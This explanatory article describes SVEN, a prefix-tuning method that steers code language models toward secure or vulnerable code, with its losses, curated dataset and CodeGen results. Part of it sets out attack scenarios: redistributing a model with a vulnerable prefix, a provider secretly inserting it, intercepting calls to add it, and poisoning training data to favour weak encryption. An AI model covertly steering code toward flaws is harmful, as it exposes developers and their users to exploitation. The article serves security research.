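# SVEN: Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev's method for making code language models write safer or less safe code

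## The problem of insecure generated code and the task the paper defined

SVEN is a method for making a code language model, a language model trained on source code, write more secure or less secure programs, as the user chooses. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, first described it in a February 2023 preprint, *Controlling Large Language Models to Generate Secure and Vulnerable Code*, which called it svGen. A revised version, *Large Language Models for Code*, appeared that November at ACM CCS, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. SVEN adds a prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors that the model processes before the programmer's text, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. One prefix pushes the model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code. In the conference paper's main test, the secure prefix raised the share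 of secure programs written by a mid-sized open model from 59% to 92%.

SVEN was a response to security flaws in AI-generated code. Code assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, had spread quickly since 2021, and researchers kept finding well-known flaws in the suggestions. These flaws arise from how the underlying models produce a program.

### How a code language model writes a program

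A code language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. The user supplies a prompt, usually the beginning of a program or a comment describing what the program should do. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a special end token or the text reaches the length limit. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick less likely tokens more often. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one.

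Earlier text influences later text through a mechanism called attention. For every token so far, each layer of the model stores two vectors, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a further vector, the query, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes an average of the stored values that gives most weight to the best matches. He and Vechev use the term hidden states for these stored keys and values. They write $h_t$ for the hidden state at position $t$ and $h_{<t}$ for all the hidden states before it. The probability of a whole program $x$ is then

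$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|x|} P(x_t \mid h_{<t})$$

or, in words, the probability of each token given everything before it, multiplied together over the length of the program. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that this product comes out high for the programs in an enormous corpus, much of it public code from GitHub. The model therefore learns what programmers usually write. No term in the formula stands for whether the code is safe.

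At the first token there is nothing before, so $h_{<1}$ is normally empty. SVEN puts its prefix there.

### CWE, CodeQL and one vulnerability

Security researchers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It has more than 400 numbered categories of software weakness, such as CWE-089, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. MITRE also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, CWE-079, ranked second in 2021 and first in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

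He and Vechev illustrate their method with a case of cross-site scripting from a real open-source project. A Python function fetched some content for a web page with the line

```
content = await self.content
```

and returned it unaltered. The trouble is that `self.content` may hold text from an untrusted user. If that user has typed in a script, the browser of anyone who opens the page will run it. The project's developer fixed the flaw by changing the one line to

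```
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The function `markupsafe.escape` replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that a browser displays as plain text, so the script appears on the page as harmless text. The two versions behave alike on ordinary text, so both will pass a test that uses only ordinary text. When a model generates this function, the code will probably have the flaw if the token after `content =` is `await`, and probably won't if it is the start of `markupsafe`.

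Researchers need an automatic way to check thousands of generated programs, and most of the work around SVEN uses CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which examines code without running it. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, the tool converts source code into a database that records its syntax, its names and types, and the paths along which data flows, then runs queries against that database. A query for cross-site scripting can search for a path from user input to a web page with no escaping function along the way. Each query covers one kind of pattern, so a clean result only means that the query did not find that pattern. He and Vechev also found that one official query missed real flaws and another flagged safe code, and CodeQL's developers confirmed both errors.

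### The Copilot studies of 2021 and 2022

He and Vechev built most directly on *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues from August 2021, two months after Copilot's release as a technical preview. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 incomplete programs, called scenarios, each designed so that a naive completion could contain one particular CWE. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, discarded those that would not compile or parse, and checked the rest for only that weakness, using CodeQL where possible and otherwise by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 programs they checked were vulnerable.

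Results varied very widely around the average. All 21 usable completions of a C program for listing a directory were open to command injection, whereas only two of 21 completions of a web page that greets a visitor by name had a cross-site scripting flaw. Copilot produced both the flaw and the fix from the same greeting-page prompt. Its third-ranked suggestion inserted the visitor's name into the page unescaped, and its fourth-ranked suggestion passed the name through an `escape` function first. He and Vechev started from the observation that the training corpus contains both secure and insecure code, and that the model can write both, in proportions that come from the corpus.

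The 40% figure needs some care because the researchers built the situations it describes to be risky. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that another group found certain CWEs in only around 2% of Copilot's output on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems not focused on security. For the 40% figure, Pearce and colleagues also did not check whether the programs worked, so a completion that updated a database record when the prompt asked to delete it could still count as secure.

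Programmers also do not accept every suggestion, so Sandoval and colleagues ran a randomised trial. They gave 58 students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students had an assistant built on Codex, the OpenAI model family behind Copilot. Three of the researchers checked all the submissions by hand, because CodeQL's error rates on this code were too high for their purposes. They then tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line was more than 10% higher than the control group's. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the basic tests fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06). They found no conclusive evidence that assistants make code less secure.

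This result is only somewhat reassuring, because the comparison is with unaided students and both groups averaged about two severe weaknesses per compiling function. Of the bugs in the assisted group's code, 36% came from the model's suggestions and 63% from the students, roughly in proportion to how much of the code each had written.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, mostly students, five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The 33 who had an assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the others on four of the five tasks, and were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. The two trials conflict less than their main results suggest, because Perry and colleagues saw mixed effects only on the C task. Perhaps an assistant does little extra harm in C, where people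 often mismanage memory without one, and more harm in tasks like encryption, where a plausible default can be wrong. It is hard to say with samples this small.

All these figures describe Codex models from 2021 and 2022, which later models have since replaced. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that newer versions of Copilot improved but still produced insecure code.

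### Controlled code generation

He and Vechev proposed to give the model a second input. Besides the prompt, the user supplies a property $c$, which is either "secure" or "vulnerable", and the model generates code under the conditional probability

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{|x|} P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

He and Vechev called this task controlled code generation. The model still generates one token at a time from left to right, but each step now also depends on $c$. The idea came from earlier work on ordinary prose, where researchers steered language models towards a given sentiment or away from toxic language. He and Vechev knew of no previous attempt to do this for security.

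In this task, "secure" code is free of one or more specified weaknesses, but it may still have others. The conference version also includes functional correctness in the task, so the model must keep its ability to write code that works. Without this requirement, a model could solve the task trivially by writing functions that do nothing, since such functions have very few vulnerabilities.

The older tasks in this area all start from a finished program. For the web-page function, a vulnerability detector receives the complete code and labels it secure or vulnerable. A repair tool receives the flawed version and inserts the call to `markupsafe.escape`. A bug-injection tool, which researchers use to create test cases, turns sound code into flawed code. In controlled code generation, the model may receive only the function's opening line, `async def html_content(self):`, and the label, and has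 to write the rest. He and Vechev call this task the dual of detection because the label is now an input instead of the output. Controlled generation lets users act against flaws without first finding them, but the label only shifts probabilities, so a user who asks for secure code still has to check the result.

### Hardening, adversarial testing and misuse

With $c$ set to "secure", the method is used for security hardening, which means making an existing model's output safer. This requires training against the model and loading vectors into its hidden states. Anyone can do this with an open model such as CodeGen, the Salesforce family on which He and Vechev ran most of their experiments, but only the developer can do it with a closed model. A programmer who subscribes to Copilot cannot apply SVEN to it because they can only send text and receive text back.

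When $c$ is set to "vulnerable", the same method performs what the conference paper calls adversarial testing, which assesses the model's security from an attacker's standpoint by measuring how far the security of its code can fall while the code still works. The preprint more bluntly called this a malicious use case. In one of its scenarios, someone attaches the vulnerable prefix to an open model and redistributes the result to unsuspecting users. In another, the provider of a code-completion service attaches the prefix so that it can exploit its customers later. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev add that an attacker might not need permission to modify the model, since it could be enough to train a prefix on a copy, then intercept calls to the original and insert the prefix each time. Because the method is designed to preserve ordinary programming ability, the usual tests of usefulness would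 be a poor way to detect the attack. The preprint nonetheless promised to release all code, models and datasets, which would let others train the vulnerable prefix as well as the secure one.

In February 2023, the same month as the SVEN preprint, GitHub (2023) announced a filter for Copilot that blocks insecure suggestions in real time and replaces them with alternatives. The filter uses language models to imitate a static analyser, which lets it work on unfinished code, and it focused on hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection. It acts on suggestions the model has already produced, while SVEN changes how likely the model is to produce insecure ones, so a provider could use both. The filter's effectiveness is difficult to judge because the announcement gives no figures for it.

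Earlier work had already used data poisoning to attack code-completion models. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) planted specially written files in the models' training data or fine-tuned the models on such files directly. One aim was to make the models recommend ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns in the original text. In one attack on a completer based on GPT-2, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. This kind of poisoning requires the ability to change the training data or the weights, and it targeted single settings, such as an encryption mode or a protocol version. SVEN works on a trained model without changing its weights, and it covers broader weaknesses whose fixes can involve several lines of code. It can also improve security, which was not a goal of the poisoning attacks.

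Poisoning has some advantages over SVEN, though. Someone who poisons public code needs no access to the deployed model, whereas SVEN's vulnerable prefix has to be present every time the model runs. Schuster and colleagues could also target a single developer or repository and leave everyone else's suggestions almost unchanged.

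## How the prefixes steer the model and how they are trained

SVEN implements the label $c$ as a choice between two prefixes. Each prefix is a sequence of $N$ vectors with the same shape as the model's hidden states, so each vector contains a key and a value for every layer. To generate secure code, SVEN loads the secure prefix as the initial hidden states $h_{<1}$, then runs the model as usual. Every token in the prompt and output can attend to the prefix as though it were earlier text. The prefixes work independently, so a user can keep only one, or remove both to restore the original model. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of such defences, classes SVEN as a white-box method, which means it needs access to the model's internals.

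Li and Liang (2021) introduced the technique for ordinary prose in *Prefix-Tuning*, as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so each task needs its own full copy of the model. Li and Liang instead left GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix about 0.1% of the model's size. This roughly matched fine-tuning at turning tables of data into sentences, and did better on average when training examples were few. That was useful to He and Vechev because good examples of security fixes are hard to obtain.

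### What the prefix does inside attention

Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, known as heads. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that a prefix changes the output $o$ of a head to

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,\Delta o$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, between 0 and 1, and $\Delta o$ is a weighted average of the prefix's value vectors. Both depend on the current token's query, so a fixed prefix can have a strong effect at one point in a program, such as just after `content =` in the web-page function, and hardly any elsewhere. But $\Delta o$ is always a mixture of the same $N$ vectors, so a prefix of five vectors gives each head at most five directions in which to move.

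Within a single layer, the prefix reduces the attention on every other token by the same factor, so it cannot make the model attend more to one word of the prompt relative to another. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* treats this as a basic limitation of prefix-tuning. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change the attention pattern considerably in deep models, where each layer works on the altered output of the one below.

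Wang and colleagues give a different explanation for prefix-tuning's poor results on recent large models. The prefix shares attention with every other token, so its influence shrinks as the text grows. If all keys matched a query equally well, eight prefix vectors would receive about 7% of the attention after 100 tokens of text and less than 1% after 1,000. Training can compensate by finding prefix keys that match strongly, but Wang and colleagues still found that prefix-tuning consistently performed worse than LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and has largely replaced prefix-tuning. He and Vechev describe the prefix's influence as long-term, but it may be weaker in a long file than in a short function.

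### Size and training cost

*CodeGen* (2022), the paper that introduced the models, gives the smallest one 20 layers with 16 heads each, and every head uses keys and values of 64 numbers. One prefix vector therefore has 2 × 20 × 16 × 64 = 40,960 numbers, and a prefix of five vectors has 204,800. Two prefixes have 409,600, or about 0.12% of the model's 350 million parameters, which is close to the 0.115% that He and Vechev report. Their percentages therefore appear to count both prefixes, so a user who loads only one adds about half as much.

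| Model | Vectors per prefix | Extra parameters | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 5 | 0.115% | 0.5 hours | under 40 GB |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 8 | 0.094% | 1 hour | under 40 GB |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 12 | 0.092% | 2.5 hours | under 80 GB |

Following Li and Liang, He and Vechev chose prefix lengths that keep the total number of prefix parameters near 0.1% of the model's. Pretraining a model of this kind takes days to months on a GPU cluster.

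### Why trained vectors can do more than text

A simpler approach would be to put a comment such as "The following code is secure" before the prompt. However, the model converts each token of the comment into a fixed vector, so the writer can only choose among the vectors of real tokens, whereas training can give a prefix any values. Training can also set the prefix's keys and values directly at every layer, while text enters at the first layer and affects higher layers only through the model's computation. Li and Liang expected this control over all layers to make prefixes more expressive than vectors trained only at the input.

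Vectors are also easier to optimise than words. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a set of numbers through many small adjustments, but words can't be adjusted this way. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best text prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, even with a reasonable limit on the prompt's length, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

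A small experiment by Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) shows both the advantage of trained vectors over real tokens and its limits. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, they trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a prefix that would prepare a network for one particular coin. Six trained vectors did this better than the best sequence of six real tokens, found by trying every possible sequence. But when the target was a mixture of two coins with different biases, even trained vectors could not make the network predict optimally, although adjusting the weights could. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* likewise concludes that prefix-tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

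These findings suggest that prefixes are best at bringing out behaviour the model already has. That suits SVEN, because code models already write both secure and insecure code. He and Vechev similarly expect a small dataset to be enough because the model still does its original task of writing code and the prefix draws on the model's existing knowledge. A prefix would probably help much less with a safe practice missing from the model's pretraining data.

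### Building the dataset

SVEN learns from pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after. He and Vechev took the pairs from existing collections of GitHub commits, sets of changes that a developer records together. They chose three collections and left out those that covered only a few projects or kinds of flaw, because the prefixes had to work in everyday programming. CrossVul and Big-Vul draw on CVE records, a public register of individual vulnerabilities, and are mostly C and C++. VUDENC covers Python and was built by searching commit messages for keywords.

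None of these was ready for use. The keyword search had produced many false positives, including a supposed fix for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The commit message contained words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. Training on this pair would have made the secure prefix steer the model toward one directory name over another.

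The CVE-based collections had more genuine fixes, but developers often clean up other code in the same commit. One commit to YARA, a tool for identifying malware, fixed a vulnerability and also restructured a function, and comparing the two versions automatically does not show which changes concern security. Other fixes were specific to one project. A fix in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, relied on `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, which only that project uses. A model that learned to insert this check in other programs would write code that does not compile.

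He and Vechev found no accurate way to detect these faults automatically, so they inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 of 15,207 pairs of changed programs. They relied on their own expertise to choose the pairs, and they state that they did not adjust the selection to suit the test scenarios. The pairs contain 1,606 functions and cover nine CWEs. Each CWE is on MITRE's top-25 list, had more than 40 usable fixes, and can be checked automatically.

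| Weakness | Functions | Language | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-089) | 408 | Python | 18 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 290 | C/C++ | 188 |
| OS command injection (CWE-078) | 212 | mostly Python | 29 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 156 | C/C++ | 174 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 128 | C/C++ | 112 |
| Path traversal (CWE-022) | 114 | Python and C/C++ | 59 |
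| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 112 | C/C++ | 199 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | 100 | mostly Python | 33 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 86 | C/C++ | 128 |

The coverage is uneven. SQL injection makes up a quarter of the functions, while integer overflow accounts for 86, and all of the functions are in Python, C or C++. He and Vechev acknowledge the gaps in weaknesses and languages, and suggest filling them by using analysers such as CodeQL to find more fixes, or by asking users of code-completion services to submit insecure suggestions along with corrections.

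Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev used 1,440 functions for training and 166 for validation. A single training run produces both prefixes and covers all nine weaknesses. Separate prefixes for each weakness would have required nine runs, and a defender normally wants protection against all of them.

### Changed and unchanged code

A fix usually alters only a small part of a function. He and Vechev observed that in their pairs the changed code determines whether the function is secure, and the rest is neutral. Their training therefore pushes the prefixes towards secure or vulnerable code on the changed tokens, while keeping the model's predictions on the unchanged tokens close to what they were without a prefix.

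A mask records which tokens belong to which part. For each token $x_t$, the mask value $m_t$ is 1 if the token lies in changed code and 0 otherwise. The result depends on whether the software compares the two versions as whole programs, line by line or character by character. In the cross-site scripting example, where the developer wrapped `await self.content` in a call to an escaping function, the masks select the following code:

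| Mask | Vulnerable version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Program | the whole function | the whole function |
| Line | `content = await self.content` | `content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)` |
| Character | nothing | `markupsafe.escape(` and the final `)` |

The program mask does not distinguish changed code from neutral code. The character mask is the most precise, but this fix only adds characters, so the mask selects nothing in the vulnerable version and the vulnerable prefix learns nothing from that function. SVEN therefore uses character masks for secure programs and line masks for vulnerable ones. The secure prefix learns to write the call to `markupsafe.escape`, and the vulnerable prefix learns to write the whole unescaped line.

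A small drawback of this compromise is that the opening `content =`, which the two versions share, counts as neutral in the secure version but as changed code in the vulnerable one. Training therefore discourages the secure prefix from changing the model's predictions there, but also encourages the two prefixes to produce different predictions.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that training minimizes. SVEN combines three losses, and gradient descent adjusts only the numbers in the prefixes. In the formulas, $P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$ is the probability of a token when the model uses the prefix that matches the program's label $c$, and $\neg c$ is the opposite label.

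The conditional language modelling loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

This is the usual training loss of a language model, except that the mask restricts it to changed tokens. It falls as the matching prefix makes those tokens more likely. For a secure program, lowering the loss trains the secure prefix to make the fix more likely.

The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same changed tokens:

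$$\mathcal{L}_{CT} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

The contrastive loss falls as the matching prefix makes a token more likely than the opposite prefix does, so training also makes the vulnerable prefix steer the model away from the call to `markupsafe.escape`. He and Vechev took this loss from earlier work on controlling generated prose, which applied it to the entire text.

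A calculation for a single changed token, using natural logarithms, shows that each loss covers a case the other misses. The last column is the sum of the two losses, with the contrastive loss multiplied by 4, the weight that He and Vechev used.

| Probability, matching prefix | Probability, opposite prefix | Language modelling loss | Contrastive loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.288 | 1.662 |
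| 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.813 | 0.288 | 3.964 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 3.283 |

If the desired prefix gives the desired token a probability of 0.6 and the opposite prefix gives it 0.2, the contrastive loss is $-\ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.288$. The loss is the same for 0.06 and 0.02 because it depends only on the ratio, even though the model would now rarely write the desired token. The language modelling loss, however, rises from 0.511 to 2.813. If both prefixes give the token a probability of 0.6, the language modelling loss is again 0.511, but the contrastive loss rises to 0.693.

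The remaining loss applies to the unchanged tokens and is there to preserve the model's ability to write working code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} (1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x \mid h_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(x \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose the original model gives two next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the prefix changes this to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368$. The comparison covers every token in the vocabulary, including those that do not appear in the training program. An ordinary language modelling loss on the unchanged code would have trained the prefixes to imitate the style of these 1,440 functions.

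The overall loss is the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + w_{CT}\,\mathcal{L}_{CT} + w_{KL}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

He and Vechev set $w_{CT}$ to 4.0 for every model. They set $w_{KL}$ to 1.6 for the two smaller CodeGen models and 2.0 for the largest, but needed 3.2 for two other open models, InCoder and SantaCoder, so $w_{KL}$ will probably need tuning when SVEN is applied to a new model. They trained the prefix vectors directly. Li and Liang had found this unstable, so they generated their vectors with an extra network, which they discarded after training.

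### Limits of the design

He and Vechev concede that keeping token probabilities similar is "only an indirect proxy" for keeping programs correct. The training never runs any programs. A small shift in probabilities can break a function by changing `<` to `<=`, while a large shift may only change a variable's name, which does no harm. The KL loss also leaves out the changed tokens, which are the ones the prefixes alter most. They suggest a more direct method, which is to reward the model during training when its programs pass unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour).

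The other limit He and Vechev discuss is that the prefix does not adapt to the prompt. The model receives the same vectors whether the user is writing a database query in Python or copying a buffer in C. Attention makes their effect vary from token to token, but a handful of vectors must cover all nine weaknesses. They expect that a prompt-dependent prefix could be more expressive and more accurate. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) had already tried something similar for prose. It combined a fixed prefix for the task with others that varied according to information about the input, and outperformed ordinary prefix-tuning on a range of tasks. For code, that information might be the programming language or the kind of operation the user is about to write.

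## What the experiments on CodeGen and other models found

He and Vechev tested the prefixes on 18 scenarios, two for each of the nine weaknesses in the training data. They adapted these incomplete programs from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues, whereas the training data came from GitHub fixes. They rewrote three C scenarios in Python because most of their training examples for those weaknesses were in Python. They dropped two of the original scenarios, one because it did not suit a model that writes from left to right and the other because it led the models to write unsafe code every time.

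### The security rate

For each scenario, the model wrote 25 completions. He and Vechev removed duplicates and programs that would not compile or parse, then checked the remaining valid programs with a CodeQL query for the target weakness. Their measure is

$$\text{security rate} = \frac{\text{secure programs}}{\text{valid programs}}$$

They repeated the whole procedure 10 times and averaged the results.

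In the scenario labelled "CWE-079 0-py", the program greets a visitor to a web page by name. Without a prefix, the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote an average of 7.2 duplicates, which left 17.8 valid programs. Of these, 4.9 were secure, so the security rate was 4.9/17.8, or 28%. A typical flawed completion was

```
return "Hello %s!" % username
```

With the secure prefix, all 13.7 valid programs were secure, usually because the model wrote

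```
return "Hello, " + escape(username) + "!"
```

With the vulnerable prefix, none of the 10.9 valid programs were secure.

Because duplicates count only once, the security rate can differ from the chance that a single suggestion is secure. Suppose a model writes the same flawed program 20 times and five different secure ones. Its security rate is 5/6, or 83%, although only a fifth of its suggestions are secure. The rate can also be lower than that chance, when the repeated program is the secure one. The difference matters most in scenarios with few distinct answers, such as one on out-of-bounds reads where only about five of the 25 completions remained.

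### Overall results

At temperature 0.4, the secure prefix raised CodeGen 2.7B's overall security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. These figures are unweighted averages across the 18 scenarios. The secure prefix brought the rate above 85% at every model size. The vulnerable prefix lowered it by 23.5 percentage points for the 350-million-parameter model, 22.3 for the 2.7-billion one and 25.3 for the 6.1-billion one, so the larger models were no harder to steer towards vulnerable code.

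An independent test supports the attack results. In *SecCoder*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) retrained the vulnerable prefix on He and Vechev's data and measured security rates of 35.0%, 37.2% and 43.0% for the three model sizes. Their figure for the 2.7B model is within half a percentage point of the original.

The exact averages depend on which scenarios are included. If the dropped scenario in which the generated code was always unsafe had been included, with every model scoring 0% on it, the secure prefix's average would have fallen from 92.3% to about 87%. The original model's would have fallen to 56%, so the gap between them would have stayed large.

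Temperature affects the results on individual scenarios more than the general pattern. At a temperature of 0.1, CodeGen without a prefix was either almost fully secure or almost fully insecure on a given scenario. The secure prefix did better, reaching a security rate of 100% on 16 of the 18 scenarios. When the prefix makes the safe version the most likely one, a low temperature removes most of the remaining unsafe completions.

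### Differences between weaknesses

The overall averages hide large differences between weaknesses. The table gives the mean of the two scenarios for each weakness, calculated from He and Vechev's program counts for CodeGen 2.7B at temperature 0.4.

| Weakness | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 81% | 100% | 1% |
| OS command injection | 15% | 97% | 5% |
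| Path traversal | 78% | 95% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 81% | 100% | 59% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 67% | 89% | 69% |
| Null pointer dereference | 15% | 70% | 2% |
| Use after free | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Integer overflow | 79% | 90% | 86% |

The first four weaknesses have Python scenarios and the other five have C scenarios. Both prefixes worked much better in Python. Across the eight Python scenarios, the secure prefix raised the average security rate from 49% to 98% and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 6%. Across the ten C scenarios, the secure prefix raised it from 67% to 88%, while the vulnerable prefix lowered it only to 61%. In one integer-overflow scenario, the vulnerable prefix even raised the rate, from 58% to 73%.

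Part of the reason is that in three of the C scenarios, all or nearly all programs were secure with either prefix or with none. He and Vechev explain in the preprint that the prompt for one of these scenarios, on integer overflow, was too broad for the generated programs to contain the flaw.

The kind of fix may also matter. The Python fixes often replace one familiar call with another. For path traversal, the model without a prefix sometimes joined a user's file name to a folder with `os.path.join`, which lets the user reach files outside the folder. With the secure prefix, it almost always used `safe_join`. For OS command injection, the secure prefix led it to pass the command as a list of arguments instead of one string for the shell to interpret. Safe C code more often depends on details elsewhere in the program, such as the length of an array or whether some memory is still in use. The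 C training functions were also several times longer on average than the Python ones, which may have made the relevant pattern harder to learn.

Some C scenarios still improved a lot. When a program had to look up an entry in a three-element array, the model often checked only that the index was below 3, so a negative index could crash the program. With the secure prefix, the model almost always checked both ends of the range. In the hardest case, a null pointer scenario, CodeGen never wrote secure code without a prefix, and the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs to only 48%.

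In one trained scenario, "CWE-416 1-c", the secure prefix lowered the security rate by 11.3 points, from about 91% to 80%. This scenario tests for use after free (using memory after the program has released it). The vulnerable prefix produced almost the same rate as the secure prefix.

### Functional correctness

He and Vechev used a separate set of problems, HumanEval, to test whether the prefixes damaged ordinary programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval's 164 hand-written problems to test OpenAI's Codex. Each problem has a function's opening line, a description and unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

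The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. To estimate it, the researcher generates $n$ programs per problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the number $c$ that pass. The score is the average over all problems of

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ without replacement all fail. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3, and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. A high pass@100 means that a model can solve many problems within 100 attempts, but someone has to run the tests to find which programs work.

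| CodeGen size | Prefix | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | none | 6.7 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| 350M | secure | 6.0 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 350M | vulnerable | 6.8 | 10.7 | 19.3 |
| 2.7B | none | 14.0 | 26.0 | 41.6 |
| 2.7B | secure | 11.7 | 24.7 | 41.0 |
| 2.7B | vulnerable | 12.5 | 24.0 | 39.8 |
| 6.1B | none | 18.6 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| 6.1B | secure | 16.9 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| 6.1B | vulnerable | 17.6 | 28.3 | 49.1 |

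He and Vechev conclude that SVEN "closely matches" the original models. That is a fair description of pass@100, which fell by only 0.6 points for the 2.7B model with the secure prefix, but it is too generous for pass@1. That model's pass@1 fell from 14.0 to 11.7, which means it solved about 16% fewer problems on the first attempt. The relative falls for the 350M and 6.1B models were about 10% and 9%.

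The difference between the scores suggests that the model with the prefix can still solve nearly the same problems but produces working solutions less often. A programmer who sees one suggestion at a time would notice this more than someone who can generate 100 programs and test them all. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that an autocomplete tool usually has no unit tests to help it choose among its suggestions.

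### Ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. He and Vechev ran their ablations on CodeGen 2.7B at temperature 0.4.

They first replaced the prefixes with the comments "The following code is secure" and "The following code is vulnerable", which gave no control over security. They then fine-tuned the whole model on their dataset, using the same comments as labels. The labels still had no effect, and the model lost its ability to write correct programs. This is strong evidence against that form of fine-tuning, though other forms might do better on the same data.

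The comments in He and Vechev's test were a weak form of text prompt. Text can influence security when it contains more useful information than a label. Pearce and colleagues had found that Copilot's suggestions changed greatly when the prompt already contained a safe or unsafe database function. SecCoder, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same effect by searching a library for a secure function similar to the prompt and adding it as an example. This raised the security rate of unmodified models by an average of about 12 points.

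The ablations also support treating changed and unchanged code separately. Training with the program mask, which treats the whole function as relevant to security, gave the weakest control. The line mask and the character mask each did better, and SVEN's mixture of the two did best.

Setting the loss weights involves a trade-off between security control and correctness. As He and Vechev raised the weight of the contrastive loss from 0.25 to 4, control over security improved and pass@10 stayed about the same. Above 4, correctness fell significantly. The KL loss keeps predictions on unchanged code close to the original model's. At weights below 1.6, control was strong but the model did worse on HumanEval than the original. Higher weights preserved correctness but weakened control.

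In the preprint, He and Vechev chose the KL weight based on security and how many programs compiled, without running unit tests. They set it to 0.1 for the 350M model, while the conference version uses 1.6. Compiling is a much easier standard to meet than correctness, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer.

Another experiment on the 350M model in the preprint varied the prefix length. A prefix of five vectors gave the best security rate, and longer prefixes made more programs fail to compile. Extra vectors let training change the model's output more, including in unwanted ways.

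The last ablation tested whether selecting the training data by hand had helped. He and Vechev trained new prefixes on all 15,207 pairs of changed programs from the original collections, about 19 times as many as they had kept. Training took about 19 times as long, and the new prefixes did worse on both security control and correctness. The false fixes and unrelated edits in the larger collection evidently outweighed the benefit of having more data.

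### Reworded prompts and other models

A programmer can describe the same task in many ways, so He and Vechev reused a set of reworded prompts from Pearce and colleagues. The basic task is to remove an email address from a subscription database without allowing SQL injection. The changes across the 16 variants include spelling mistakes, tabs instead of spaces, a famous programmer named as the author, and an example of an unsafe database function.

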